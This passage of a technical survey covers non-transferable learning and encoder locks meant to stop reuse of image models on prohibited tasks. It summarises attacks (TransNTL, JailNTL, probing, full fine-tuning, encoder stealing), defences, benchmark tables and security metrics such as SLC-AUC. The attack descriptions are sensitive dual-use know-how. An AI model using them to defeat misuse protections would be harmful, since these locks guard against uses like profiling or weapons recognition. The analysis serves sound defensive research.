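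Ordinary fine-tuning on the same CIFAR-10 images left target accuracy unchanged, at 10.1% and 9.9%. Adding the altered copies raised it to 44.8% and 59.3%, and flattening the error added a few more points. The training sets had 8,000 images, so 10% is 800. With 80 labelled CIFAR-10 images, TransNTL still raised the CUTI-domain model's accuracy on STL-10 to 57.2%.

Hong and colleagues also propose a defence against TransNTL. While training the lock, the owner adds a term that makes predictions on altered source images match those on clean ones, to leave the attack nothing to repair. With this term added to CUTI-domain, target accuracy on STL-10 stayed at 10.0% after the attack, but on VisDA it still rose from 7.0% to 23.6%, over two thirds of the unlocked model's accuracy. The defence covers the kinds of alteration the owner thought of, and an attacker who knows the design could try others,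 such as changes of colour or style. It also doesn't directly address attackers who have images from the target domain.

### Disguising the target images

TransNTL changes the model's weights, so an attacker who can only send images to the model and read its outputs can't use it. JailNTL, introduced in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), changes the images instead. It needs a small amount of source data and some unlabelled target images.

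The attacker trains a "disguising" network to make target images resemble source images. The attacker also trains a second network to distinguish the disguised images from real source images, and trains the first to make the second misclassify them. With only this training, the disguising network could produce convincing source images of the wrong object, so a third network has to reconstruct the original image from the disguised one. If the disguise had turned a horse into a truck, the reconstruction would probably fail.

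The locked model's outputs supply two more clues. It is overconfident on target images and puts nearly all of them in one class, so the attacker adjusts the disguise until confidence and class balance look as they do on source data. The measure of balance is entropy,

E = −Σ P(i) · log P(i),

where P(i) is the share of images that the model assigns to class i. For ten classes, E is 0 when every image goes into one class and about 2.3 when the classes are equal. The attacker can't compute slopes through a model they can't see, so they estimate them by making small changes and watching the outputs.

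JailNTL raised target accuracy by up to 55.7 percentage points with 1% of the source data. In some tests it beat attacks that fine-tune the weights, by up to 34.2 points. Keeping the weights on a server therefore doesn't make an NTL model safe, at least when the model returns a full set of scores for each image, as JailNTL assumes. Matching the class balance should work less well when the attacker's images are mostly of one class.

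*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) studies an attacker with even less data, who has no real images and trains a new network to imitate the locked one.

### A benchmark of five locks

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, tested five locks against the same 15 attacks. The locks were NTL, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. H-NTL separates an image's content from its style and trains the model to answer by style alone on the target domain. SOPHON simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training.

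They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share most of their classes, using a network called VGG-13. Each attack had 10% of the training set and up to 50 passes over it. They divided the attacks by the attacker's data:

- **Labelled source images:** four ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, plus TransNTL.
- **Labelled target images:** the same four kinds of fine-tuning, which either kept or reset the last layer and trained either that layer or the whole network.
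- **Unlabelled target images:** six methods of "source-free domain adaptation", which were invented to help a model adjust to new conditions. In a typical one, the model guesses labels for the new images and trains on the guesses it has most reason to trust.

Each cell below gives source accuracy, then target accuracy. Each of the last two columns shows the attack of its kind with the highest target accuracy. An unlocked model scored 88.2% on the source and 65.7% on the target without target labels.

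| Lock | Before | TransNTL | Labelled target images | Unlabelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 81.7 / 44.3 | 23.9 / 37.8 | 71.5 / 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 81.3 / 61.0 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 76.1 / 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.3 / 63.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 85.0 / 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 83.8 / 60.1 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 64.8 / 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 83.1 / 60.6 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 43.6 |

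TransNTL brought every lock except NTL to within six points of the unlocked model. Ordinary fine-tuning on source images had almost no effect on NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, so all three would have passed a test that used only this kind of fine-tuning.

PLUE, a source-free adaptation method, raised NTL's target accuracy from 9.9% to 52.8% using unlabelled images. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' prediction that such methods would fail against NTL.

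Against NTL and CUTI-domain, the attacker did better without labels than with them. An attacker with labelled images can always ignore the labels and run PLUE, so the 37.8% and 15.9% in the labelled-target column can't be the best results available. Fine-tuning also severely reduced both models' source accuracy, which suggests that the training went wrong. This could easily happen if a network initially gives wrong answers with extremely high confidence and the learning rate doesn't suit it. A smaller learning rate would be the first thing for an attacker to try.

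Retraining only the last layer on target labels recovered essentially nothing from any of the locks. This seems to count against Ding and colleagues' claim that probing would get round NTL. One possible explanation is that the classes are still separate, but only barely, as in the example of the drawings, where a is 10 for every drawing and b differs by 0.2. A head trained in the ordinary way is slow to pick up such a small difference, and an attacker could speed up the training by rescaling the features first. Another possible explanation is that the last layers mix the classes but the earlier ones don't, in which case the new head should start from an earlier layer.

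The success of the unlabelled attacks favours one of these explanations over a complete loss of the classes. Images alone might reveal which pictures belong together, but not which group is called "horse". PLUE had no labels, so the names must have come from the locked model. (This argument doesn't apply to DIFO, the method behind H-NTL's 42.1%, because it also consults a public model trained on images and text. But another method, SHOT, reached 41.9% on H-NTL without that help.)

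On harder datasets, some locks removed most of the accuracy of the model they were meant to protect. On DomainNet, which has hundreds of classes in several styles, an unlocked model scored 45.6% on its source domains. NTL reduced this to 7.6% and CUPI-domain to 0.8%. H-NTL did best but still lowered it to 33.3%.

### What the attackers gained

The benchmark shows that the locks can be broken, but not whether an attacker with target labels gains anything by breaking them, because it doesn't include a model trained from scratch on the attacker's 10% or an unlocked model fine-tuned on it. The paper reports attacks only at that share and leaves other amounts of data to an online supplement, so the paper itself doesn't show how each attacker's results change with more or less data.

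For that attacker, the missing baseline could well be higher than most of the figures in the table. Wang and colleagues started all their networks from public ImageNet weights. If the benchmark did too, its 88.2% is roughly what a public network reaches after fine-tuning on a full training set from the same domain. A tenth of the labels would give a lower figure, but one as low as 37.8% would be surprising. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, so a public ImageNet network should do especially well on them. Only SOPHON's 72.9% looks hard for a public network to exceed, and even there the attacker's gain could be zero.

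Attackers without target labels can't train on the target task. They could train a model on their few source images and apply it to the target, but it would probably do worse than the 65.7% reached by a model trained on the whole source set. With TransNTL, they get 60% to 64% against four of the five locks, so the locks failed most clearly against the attackers who had the most to gain.

Even for them, the gain depends on what other models are available. Public models that match pictures with text can recognise horses and trucks without labelled examples, so an attacker doesn't need to break a lock to classify CIFAR-10. The attacks would matter more for a specialised task, such as reading an unusual kind of medical scan, where the locked model might be the only good one. None of these experiments covers such a task.

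### Newer defences

NTL's loss measures the target error of the model as released, but not its error after an attacker fine-tunes it for 50 passes. Later methods try to include that fine-tuning in the loss, which SOPHON does by simulating it. ArchLock, also from 2024, searches for network designs that perform badly on the target even with the best weights the search can find, though an attacker with enough labels could train a different design.

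*Patronus* (2025), a defence for text-to-image models, notes that earlier work on resisting fine-tuning had mostly focused on simple classification. It argues that those methods are hard to apply to image generators, which have several components and are trained on far more data.

For language models, the private-mask scheme in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* drops the target domain and is meant to hinder unauthorised fine-tuning on any task. Early in pre-training, the owner selects a sparse subnetwork, a small share of the weights, and concentrates the remaining training on it. Someone without the mask that identifies this subnetwork has to update all the weights, which doesn't match how the model was trained and makes fine-tuning unstable. In the paper's tests, the scheme consistently reduced the gains from unauthorised fine-tuning. An attacker who knows the design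 would try to infer the mask from the published weights, since those that received most of the training may look different.

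## EncoderLock: spoiling an encoder's features for one prohibited use

Non-transferable learning teaches a whole model to fail on the target domain, but an attacker can replace the head with a newly trained one. Ding and colleagues designed EncoderLock to resist this. It alters the encoder so that its features (the lists of numbers it outputs) are useless for one prohibited kind of data but still good for the authorised kind. It suits owners who offer only an encoder, as companies such as Clarifai and OpenAI do. Their customers send in data, get back features, and train their own heads on them. Ding and colleagues worry that somebody could train a head for discriminatory profiling or autonomous weapons.

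The attacker sees only the encoder's features, but can train any head on them in any way. The owner never sees the customers' data, so the lock has to be in the encoder before anyone uses it. By default, the attacker has labels for 10% of the target training data. That is 6,000 images for MNIST but only about 729 for USPS, another set of handwritten digits, which has 7,291 training images according to Stanford University.

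### Choosing which weights to change

Some of an encoder's weights matter a lot for one kind of data and very little for another. To find them, Ding and colleagues measure how steeply the target error L_T and the source error L_S change with each weight w, and give the weight the score

|∂L_T/∂w| ÷ |∂L_S/∂w|.

Suppose one weight has slopes of 0.8 for the target and 0.01 for the source, and another has 0.9 for both. Their scores are 80 and 1. The lock picks the first, because changing it can do great damage on the target with little harm to the source. Each round adds the 100 highest-scoring weights to the set the lock may change, for up to 100 rounds. In the tests on digits, the lock changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average.

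The owner then adjusts the chosen weights to minimise

L_S + log(1 + α · L_S/L_T),

with α set to 1,000. The second term falls as the target error grows relative to the source error. If L_S is 0.01, raising L_T from 0.1 to 2.3 (about the error from guessing among ten classes) lowers the term from 4.6 to 1.7. It can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to what training can gain by making the target worse. The loss in non-transferable learning needs a separate cap for this. Ding and colleagues also found that earlier losses were unstable when the source and target errors differed greatly in size.

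### Retraining a simulated attacker

Computing L_T requires a head, and an owner who used the same one throughout might end up with a lock that defeats only that head. After each round, the owner therefore plays the attacker. The owner freezes the encoder, trains a new head from random weights on labelled target images, and measures its accuracy. If it is still above a chosen goal, the owner adds more weights to the set and adjusts them against the new head. The whole procedure is a minimax problem,

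min over the encoder, max over the target head, of L_S + log(1 + α · L_S/L_T).

The head raises this quantity by getting better at the target task, which lowers L_T. The encoder then has to lower the quantity again. Creating a lock takes between 0.1 and 6 GPU-hours, and the locked encoder runs as fast as before.

### Owners without labels or images

An owner may have images from the prohibited domain but no labels for them. For this case, Ding and colleagues replace both errors with a contrastive loss, which measures how well the features distinguish one image from another. They make an altered copy of each image by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. If z_i is the feature list of image i and z̃_i that of its altered copy, the loss is the average over the batch of

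−log [ sim(z_i, z̃_i) / Σ_j sim(z_i, z̃_j) ],

where sim measures similarity and the sum runs over the altered copies of all the images. If each image resembles only its own copy, the fraction is 1 and the loss is zero. If the encoder gives 100 images identical features, every fraction is 1/100 and the loss is about 4.6. The lock keeps this loss low on source images and raises it on target images, so the target images blur together. It acts on the features directly, so the owner doesn't need to simulate an attacker's head.

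An owner who has no images can start from a description such as "military vehicles". GPT-4 writes ten prompts, and an image generator uses them to make 1,000 pictures. A separate vision encoder then checks whether any prompts produced pictures that are too alike. The pictures for "antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" were too alike because both objects have a barrel, so GPT-4 rewrote those prompts. The owner uses the final pictures as unlabelled target images.

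Ding and colleagues compared these versions on a real set of military vehicle photographs. The authorised data was ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and the encoder came from a ResNet-18.

| What the owner has | ImageNette (authorised) | Military vehicles (prohibited) |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 96.59% | 60.55% |
| Labelled images | 94.17% | 11.48% |
| Unlabelled images | 93.43% | 18.34% |
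| A description, with refined prompts | 92.86% | 23.69% |
| A description, with GPT-4's first prompts | not given | 38.61% |
| A description, with prompts written by people | not given | 41.81% |

The quality of the generated pictures mattered about as much as the prompts. With 5 generation steps per picture instead of 50, the refined prompts left accuracy on military vehicles at 46.25%.

All versions of the lock also lowered accuracy on a set of weapons from a video game, a use that nobody had prohibited, more than on ordinary vehicles or animals. Maps of the pixels the encoder relied on suggest a reason. For a tank, the original encoder relied on the gun barrel, while the one locked with labelled images relied on the tracks. An encoder that does not use barrels will presumably be bad at telling rifles apart.

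### Domain locks under probing

The main comparison uses digit images and VGG-11, a network of convolutional layers (which detect local patterns) followed by a few dense ones. Ding and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained a new head on the target. The table gives target accuracy after this attack.

| Source → target | No lock | NTL | CUTI-domain | EncoderLock, labels | EncoderLock, no labels |
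|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 96.4% | 78.1% | 93.6% | 8.47% | 16.8% |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 94.7% | 77.3% | 90.6% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| SVHN → USPS | 92.7% | 88.4% | 91.3% | 19.7% | 17.1% |
| Synthetic digits → MNIST | 97.1% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 11.9% | 76.6% |
| USPS → MNIST-M | 65.2% | 12.8% | 33.7% | 15.6% | 9.6% |

EncoderLock with labels was the only lock that worked in every row. NTL did slightly better in the last row but failed in the other four, and CUTI-domain had little effect except in the last row. EncoderLock without labels nearly failed on synthetic digits and MNIST.

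EncoderLock also reduced accuracy on the authorised task less than NTL and CUTI-domain did. With MNIST as the source, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 99.5% to 99.3%. With SVHN as the source and USPS as the target, EncoderLock lowered accuracy on SVHN from 94.0% to 87.3%, while NTL lowered it to 78.0% and CUTI-domain to 62.1%.

Plots of the features support the objection that Ding and colleagues raised against NTL. With MNIST-M as the source, NTL moved the USPS images away from the source images, but they still clustered by digit. CUTI-domain left even clearer clusters, while EncoderLock with labels left hardly any.

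These results seem to contradict the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, in which retraining the last layer recovered nothing from NTL or CUTI-domain, but the attacks replaced different parts of the network. Hong and colleagues replaced only the last dense layer of a similar network, whereas the smallest head in Ding and colleagues' tests has about 250,000 weights, which matches a single layer connected directly to the convolutional features. That would explain the results if the classes are mixed mostly in the dense layers. Digits are also easier to classify than the photographs in the benchmark, which may account for part of the difference.

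### Sixteen heads, each with one answer

Ding and colleagues tested whether the lock depended on the attacker's choice of head by trying 16 heads on the encoder locked to work on MNIST but not on USPS. The heads had one to four layers and between 0.25 million and 136 million weights. All of them scored above 99% on MNIST, and none scored more than 17.89% on USPS.

Each of the 16 heads almost certainly predicted the same digit for every image. According to Stanford University, the USPS test set has 2,007 images, of which 359 are zeros, 264 ones, 198 twos and 170 sixes. Always predicting "zero" would therefore score 17.89%, which is what 12 of the heads scored. Two scored 13.15%, one 9.87% and one 8.47%, which are the scores for always predicting "one", "two" and "six". The 8.47% in the main comparison probably has the same explanation.

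Training had probably gone wrong for the heads that always predicted "one", "two" or "six". Even if the locked encoder gives all USPS images nearly the same features, a head can still learn to predict the most common digit, which in the USPS training set is zero, with 1,194 images. Training might fail like this if the locked features were extremely large or varied by extremely small amounts.

An attacker who suspected bad scaling would rescale the features before training, or compare each new image's features directly with those of the labelled images. Either would take minutes, and Ding and colleagues don't report trying either. Changing the size of the head is a weaker test, since bad scaling could ruin the training of all 16 heads. The lock may have destroyed the information about the digits, or only made it hard to learn by the usual method.

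*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) explicitly seeks the weaker kind of protection, in which training a head on the locked features is harder than training one on the raw input. It measures difficulty with the condition number, which governs how fast gradient descent converges. The encoder it analyses is a linear map with as many outputs as inputs. If such a map is invertible, it loses no information, so an attacker could undo the difficulty by rescaling the features properly. The comparison with raw input is still a useful minimum standard for any frozen encoder, because an attacker can always train on the raw pixels instead.

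### Giving the attacker more labels

Ding and colleagues expected that an attacker who discovered the lock would collect more data, so they raised the attacker's share of the target training set from 10% to 100%. Accuracy on the target stayed low for both the labelled and unlabelled versions of the lock, although the protection weakened slightly as the attacker's share grew. Accuracy on the source stayed high throughout.

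This is also evidence about attackers with few labels. An attacker with the full training set could ignore most of it, so someone with 50 labels shouldn't get more out of the same frozen encoder by the same method. If a lock holds accuracy near 10% with all the data, an attacker should gain about nothing from probing at any label budget, because even a crude classifier trained on a few labelled digits beats guessing.

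The argument is weaker for locks that leave more accuracy on the prohibited task. An encoder trained on synthetic digits and locked with labels still reached 41.4% accuracy on SVHN and 40.9% on MNIST-M. An attacker can easily beat those figures by training from scratch with thousands of labels, but might not with 20. The experiment has no results for attackers with less than 10% of the labelled data, who would be most likely to benefit from a partly locked encoder.

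Illarionov and Khudorozhkov (2018), in *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms*, trained networks on growing shares of MNIST and found that accuracy levelled off once they used about 10% of the training set. If USPS behaves similarly, training from scratch is a strong option even at the low end of the range that Ding and colleagues tested.

### The security test

Ding and colleagues are unusual in proposing that owners judge a lock against what the attacker could achieve without the encoder. They call an encoder "secure" if it meets two conditions, since an attacker then has no reason to probe it. Accuracy on the prohibited domain must stay below a threshold, for which they suggest the accuracy of a model trained from scratch, and accuracy on the authorised domain must not fall by more than a set amount, such as 2%. With the suggested threshold, the first condition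 means that the attacker's gain, G(n), is zero or less.

The EncoderLock paper applied the test to VGG-11 with the labelled version of the lock, on three pairs of domains: MNIST to USPS, USPS to MNIST, and MNIST-M to USPS. Locking reduced accuracy on the authorised domain by 0.07%, 0.25% and 0.17%. On the prohibited domain, probing the locked encoder gave lower accuracy than training from scratch for all three pairs, so the locked encoders passed. Probing the unlocked encoders always gave higher accuracy than training from scratch, so they failed.

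This is the right comparison, and the result is encouraging for those pairs. But the curves plot accuracy against the number of passes over the data, not the number of labels, so they cover only one label budget. The test description also omits how many labels the from-scratch model had.

The pairs are also an easy test. The threshold is the accuracy of training from scratch, which is so high on digits that a lock can pass even if it leaves the encoder partly useful for the prohibited task. The encoder that still gave 41.4% on SVHN would almost certainly pass, since a from-scratch model with several thousand labels should do much better.

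Military vehicles would be a much harder test, because they vary more than digits and a from-scratch model would have fewer advantages. If such a model reached 30% accuracy with the attacker's labels, the lock made with people's prompts would fail the test, because accuracy under it was 41.81%. The lock made with refined prompts would meet the threshold, at 23.69%, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNette by 3.7 points, so it would still fail if the limit on lost authorised accuracy were 2%. The 30% is hypothetical because Ding and colleagues didn't run the from-scratch comparison on this task, although it is the closest to the misuse they want to prevent.

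An attacker who can't see the weights might also get around the lock by altering the images. The encoder trained on MNIST-M and locked against USPS, one of the pairs that passed, scored 17.8% on USPS but 98.8% on MNIST. USPS and MNIST both consist of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, so an attacker could try enlarging and padding the USPS digits until they look like MNIST ones, or train a network to disguise them, as JailNTL does. Ding and colleagues don't test this. If it worked, the lock would block only one style of scan, and the attacker could still read the digits.

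### When the unlocked encoder passes too

To show that EncoderLock works on a realistic encoder, Ding and colleagues applied it to Facebook's publicly released vision transformer, which was trained on ImageNet without labels. With ImageNette as the authorised data, they locked the encoder against one dataset at a time and then probed it with a single-layer head.

For MNIST, the lock lowered accuracy from 92.06% to 47.56%. But Illarionov and Khudorozhkov trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 7% of MNIST, or 4,200 images, and it reached 97%. They repeated this with 100 random subsets, and accuracy fell below 97% only once. The default attacker has 6,000 labels, so they would do better to train from scratch than to probe even the unlocked transformer. By the security test's first condition, the transformer was therefore secure against probing for MNIST without the lock.

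An attacker with far fewer labels could also manage without the encoder. In *Data Games* (2023), a study of how robots can share the work of collecting data, a small network with four convolutional layers reached 93.07% accuracy using about 500 images, or 0.8% of MNIST. The robots' data-collection scheme chose those images, so 500 random ones might give lower accuracy.

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) provides a similar comparison for two other datasets, using several kinds of network trained on 10% of the labels, apparently without pre-training. The last column below gives the paper's results for an ordinary vision transformer and for the paper's own design, which did best, along with the ResNet-18's result for MNIST.

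| Prohibited dataset | Unlocked transformer, probed | Locked transformer, probed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.06% | 47.56% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.99% | 36.70% | 72.7% and 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.31% | 12.07% | 40.5% and 43.2% |

CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which the unlocked transformer clearly beat the best from-scratch result, by about 10 points. There the lock deprived the attacker of something useful, though it also lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 87.26% to 82.62%. On the other two datasets, an attacker who could train the best from-scratch network had nothing to gain from the unlocked transformer, so the lock didn't protect much despite its large effect on accuracy.

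The comparison may understate what the transformer can do. ImageNette's images come from ImageNet, which the encoder learned from, so its 87.26% on ImageNette is surprisingly low, and the head or its training was probably poor. A better head or better training might raise both the locked and unlocked figures. The unlocked encoder could then fail the security test on all three datasets, and so could the locked one.

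The lock also couldn't protect this encoder in practice, because anyone can download the original. Even if the encoder were private, an attacker who wanted to recognise vehicles would probably use a good public one instead. Attacking the locked encoder would then be worthwhile only if it gave better accuracy than the public one, which is usually a higher threshold than the accuracy from training from scratch.

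### If the weights leak

EncoderLock's threat model excludes attackers who have the weights, so all its experiments keep the encoder frozen. An owner who runs the encoder on a server may consider this enough. But the security test's result doesn't apply to a leaked or published encoder, because an attacker could then fine-tune every weight.

An attacker may gain much more by fine-tuning all the weights than by training only a new last layer. In the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, which didn't include EncoderLock, a new last layer got at most 16.8% from any of the five locks, but fine-tuning all the weights on the same data got more than 50% from three of them.

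EncoderLock may be especially easy to repair, because it leaves over 99.9% of the weights unchanged on average. The encoder presumably retains most of what it learned, and fine-tuning would only have to correct the few thousand weights that spoil the features. An attacker could also look for weights with unusual values and reset those first. If the owner had locked a public encoder without otherwise changing it, the attacker could find every altered weight by comparing the locked encoder with the public copy, but could also just use the public copy instead.

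When Ding and colleagues applied a random half of the lock's changes, the encoder did worse on the authorised data than when they applied all of them. The altered weights evidently depend on one another, so undoing some of the changes at random could leave the encoder worse for every purpose. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts weights to reduce the error on the attacker's labelled images, so it can compensate for a partial repair by changing the other weights.

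An attacker with thousands of labelled digits would gain little even from fully repairing the encoder, since training from scratch already works well on digits. The gain could be much larger for a specialised task with a few dozen labels and a good private encoder. Researchers could measure it by fine-tuning the locked weights with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels and comparing the results with those from a from-scratch model and a public encoder. Ding and colleagues have published their code, which makes this test easier to run.

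An attacker may be able to get weights to fine-tune without a leak. *BESA* (2025) describes encoder stealing, in which an attacker queries an encoder and trains a surrogate to imitate its outputs. Ding and colleagues place this outside their threat model, but it affects how much protection keeping the encoder on a server provides. The attacker could query the locked encoder only with authorised images, for which its features are still good, and train the surrogate on those features. The surrogate might not inherit the failure on prohibited images, because its training data would not include the locked encoder's features for them. Even if it did inherit the failure, the attacker would hold all the surrogate's weights and could fine-tune them.

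## Non-transferable pruning: scoring a lock over the whole range of data

EncoderLock's security test covers a single label budget and an attacker who can't change the weights. The same research group had already considered a stronger attacker, who buys a smart camera, copies the face-recognition model inside it and fine-tunes every weight for another purpose. *Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) proposes deleting weights to lock a model against this attacker. It also proposes scoring any lock over many label budgets, using the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC).

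### The area between two learning curves

To compute the score, a tester draws training sets of several sizes from the target data. For each size, the tester fine-tunes the locked model and also trains the same kind of network from random weights. This gives two curves of test accuracy against the number of labels, n, on a logarithmic axis. SLC-AUC is the area between the curves, positive where the locked model is ahead and negative where it is behind. Ding and colleagues define it only in words, but in symbols it is

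SLC-AUC = ∫ [A_locked(n) − A_scratch(n)] d(log n),

from the smallest label budget tested to the largest. The part in brackets is the attacker's gain, G(n), with training from scratch as the outside option. A tester measures accuracy at only a few budgets n₁, n₂ and so on. The simplest estimate of the area joins the points with straight lines:

Σ ½ · [G(nᵢ) + G(nᵢ₊₁)] · (log nᵢ₊₁ − log nᵢ).

The score is positive if, averaged over the range, the attacker does better with the locked model than from scratch, and negative if the attacker does worse.

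The logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase in labels the same width, so the stretch from 60 to 600 labels counts as much as the stretch from 6,000 to 60,000. On a linear axis from 60 to 60,000, the second stretch would take up 90% of the width, and the score would barely reflect the results for attackers with few labels.

Here is an invented example for a target dataset of 60,000 images.

| Share of the data | Labels, n | From scratch | Locked model | Gain, G(n) |
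|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| 1% | 600 | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| 10% | 6,000 | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| 100% | 60,000 | 97% | 96% | −1 point |

A tester who used only 10% of the data would conclude that the lock works, since the attacker would do better from scratch. With logarithms to base 10, each step between rows has a width of 1, and the score is

½(0.40 + 0.20) + ½(0.20 − 0.05) + ½(−0.05 − 0.01) = 0.30 + 0.075 − 0.03 = 0.345.

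Over the whole range the lock is bad, because an attacker with 60 or 600 labels gains a great deal from the model.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm or list the shares of data used for its main scores. The base hardly matters, because changing it multiplies every score by the same constant (natural logarithms would turn 0.345 into 0.79). The range of shares matters much more. If the tester in the example had started at 10% of the data instead of 0.1%, the score would have been −0.03 and the lock would have passed.

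### Deleting weights to damage one task

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Ding and colleagues used it because they found that full fine-tuning defeated non-transferable learning (NTL) and CUTI-domain when the attacker had enough data and well-chosen settings. They thought a lock would have to reduce the network's capacity for the target task as well as adjust its weights.

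In a first trial, they deleted the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 trained on USPS digits. Deleting most of them lowered SLC-AUC on other digit sets but badly damaged accuracy on USPS. Mild pruning sometimes made the network more useful to an attacker.

Deleting weights doesn't by itself lock a model. In *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?*, Iofinova, Peste and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pruned ImageNet networks on twelve other tasks and found that they could match or beat the unpruned ones, even with a large share of their weights removed. To protect a model, pruning has to remove weights that the target task needs and the source task doesn't.

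The choice depends on a loss with three parts:

L_S − min(β, α · L_T) + R.

The first two resemble the loss of NTL without its distance term, and they keep the source error low while raising the target error up to a cap. The new term, R, measures how well the encoder's features separate the target classes. It comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, an old statistical method for telling groups apart, and equals

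R = γ · (sum of distances from each class's mean to the average of the class means) ÷ (sum of distances from each image to its own class's mean),

where γ sets its weight. Suppose the encoder gives each image one number, with two cats at 0.9 and 1.1 and two dogs at −0.9 and −1.1. The class means are 1 and −1, so the top of the fraction is 2, the bottom is 0.4, and R is 5 when γ is 1. If training moves the cats to −2 and 2.2 and the dogs to −2.2 and 2, the class means become 0.1 and −0.1, and R falls to about 0.02.

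R pushes training to merge classes even when they are already far from the source, where the distance term in NTL gives almost no push. R also doesn't change if the encoder multiplies all its features by a constant, so training can't lower R just by shrinking the features.

But R depends on class means, and classes can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. With cats at −2 and 2 and dogs at −1 and 1, R is zero, yet a head that used the distance from zero would classify all four correctly. The paper proves that, for two classes of equal size, some network both minimises R and makes the classes indistinguishable. The proof pairs each image in one class with an image in the other and gives both the same features. It doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the pairing will extend to new images or survive fine-tuning.

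### The optimisation, step by step

Training by small steps is a poor way to make weights exactly zero. Ding and colleagues therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem in two. It keeps the real weights W, a second copy Z that it pushes towards zero, and a running record U of the disagreement between them. Each round has three steps:

1. Adjust W by ordinary training to lower the loss above plus (ρ/2)·‖W − Z + U‖², a penalty for straying from Z.
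2. Choose Z to minimise λ·‖Z‖₁ + (ρ/2)·‖W − Z + U‖², where ‖Z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in Z. The solution moves each entry of W + U towards zero by λ/ρ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.
3. Add W − Z to U.

If λ/ρ is 0.1 and U starts at zero, a weight of 0.35 gives a Z of 0.25, and a weight of −0.04 gives a Z of exactly zero. U then becomes 0.10 for the first weight and −0.04 for the second, which strengthens the penalty in the next round. A weight stays nonzero only if keeping it lowers the loss enough. The rounds continue until the desired share of weights is zero, by default up to 99%, or the loss stops falling.

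The owner needs labelled images from both domains. The experiments used 10% of each dataset, and using more gave a stronger lock. With little data, the pruning may overfit to the images used. The owner also has to tune the cap β, the weight γ and the share of zeros, and the method is sensitive to all three.

### Scores on twenty pairs of digit sets

The main experiment used five digit datasets, locking a VGG-11 network on each and fine-tuning it on the other four. Every run made 30 passes over the attacker's data, by default at a learning rate of 0.001. The middle columns give the pruned models' SLC-AUC for each source, and the last two give the older locks' average over the four sources.

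| Target | MNIST | USPS | MNIST-M | SVHN | Synthetic digits | NTL, average | CUTI-domain, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | −0.47 | −0.07 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| USPS | −0.47 | – | −1.27 | −1.56 | −0.78 | 0.47 | 1.98 |
| MNIST-M | 0.16 | −0.13 | – | 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| SVHN | −0.61 | −0.64 | −0.40 | – | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic digits | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.46 | 0.51 | – | 1.56 | 1.22 |

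Pruning had the lowest score for all twenty pairs. Both older locks had positive scores for every pair, so their models still helped the attacker on average. The pruned models' scores average −0.40, although the paper's abstract gives −0.54.

Four pairs had positive scores, and the two clear failures were SVHN and synthetic digits, in both directions. Both datasets are colour pictures of digits, so a lock can hardly remove what the model needs for one without harming its performance on the other. These failures matter more than their number suggests, because an attacker is most likely to steal a model built for a task similar to their own.

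Pruning lowered source accuracy by only 0.50% on MNIST-M and left it practically unchanged on synthetic digits, while NTL lowered it by 2.57% and 1.01% respectively on the same two sets. CUTI-domain preserved source accuracy best and slightly improved it on both sets.

The average score with ResNet-18 was −1.12, and 19 of the 20 pairs had negative scores. The exception was again synthetic digits to SVHN, at 0.33.

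Results on harder photographs were more mixed. On ImageNette, pruning 80% of the weights reduced source accuracy from 83.3% to 81.7%, and the model reached 43.7% on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, compared with 64.8% for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageWoof. Pruning lowered the ImageWoof model's source accuracy by over six points, to 58.6%, and the model still reached 68.7% on ImageNette. The paper doesn't report how many target labels the attacker had in these two tests.

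The lock was also weaker on encoders pre-trained without labels. Ding and colleagues tested three trained with a contrastive loss. After pruning, two still visibly grouped images from STL-10, the prohibited dataset, by class. The researchers suspect that this kind of training separates classes so well that the separation is hard to undo. The result is discouraging for owners because many of today's most valuable encoders are trained without labels.

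### Learning rates and fine-tuning methods at 10% of the data

A further test varied the attack for one pair, MNIST to USPS, using 10% of the USPS training set (about 729 images). Each cell gives accuracy on USPS.

| Attack | Learning rate | NTL | CUTI-domain | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.001 | 79% | 56% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 73% | 95% | 32% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60% | 96% | 21% |
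| Final layers only | 0.001 | 79% | 18% | 28% |
| Final layers only | 0.0001 | 69% | 73% | 25% |
| Final layers only | 0.00001 | 26% | 7% | 13% |

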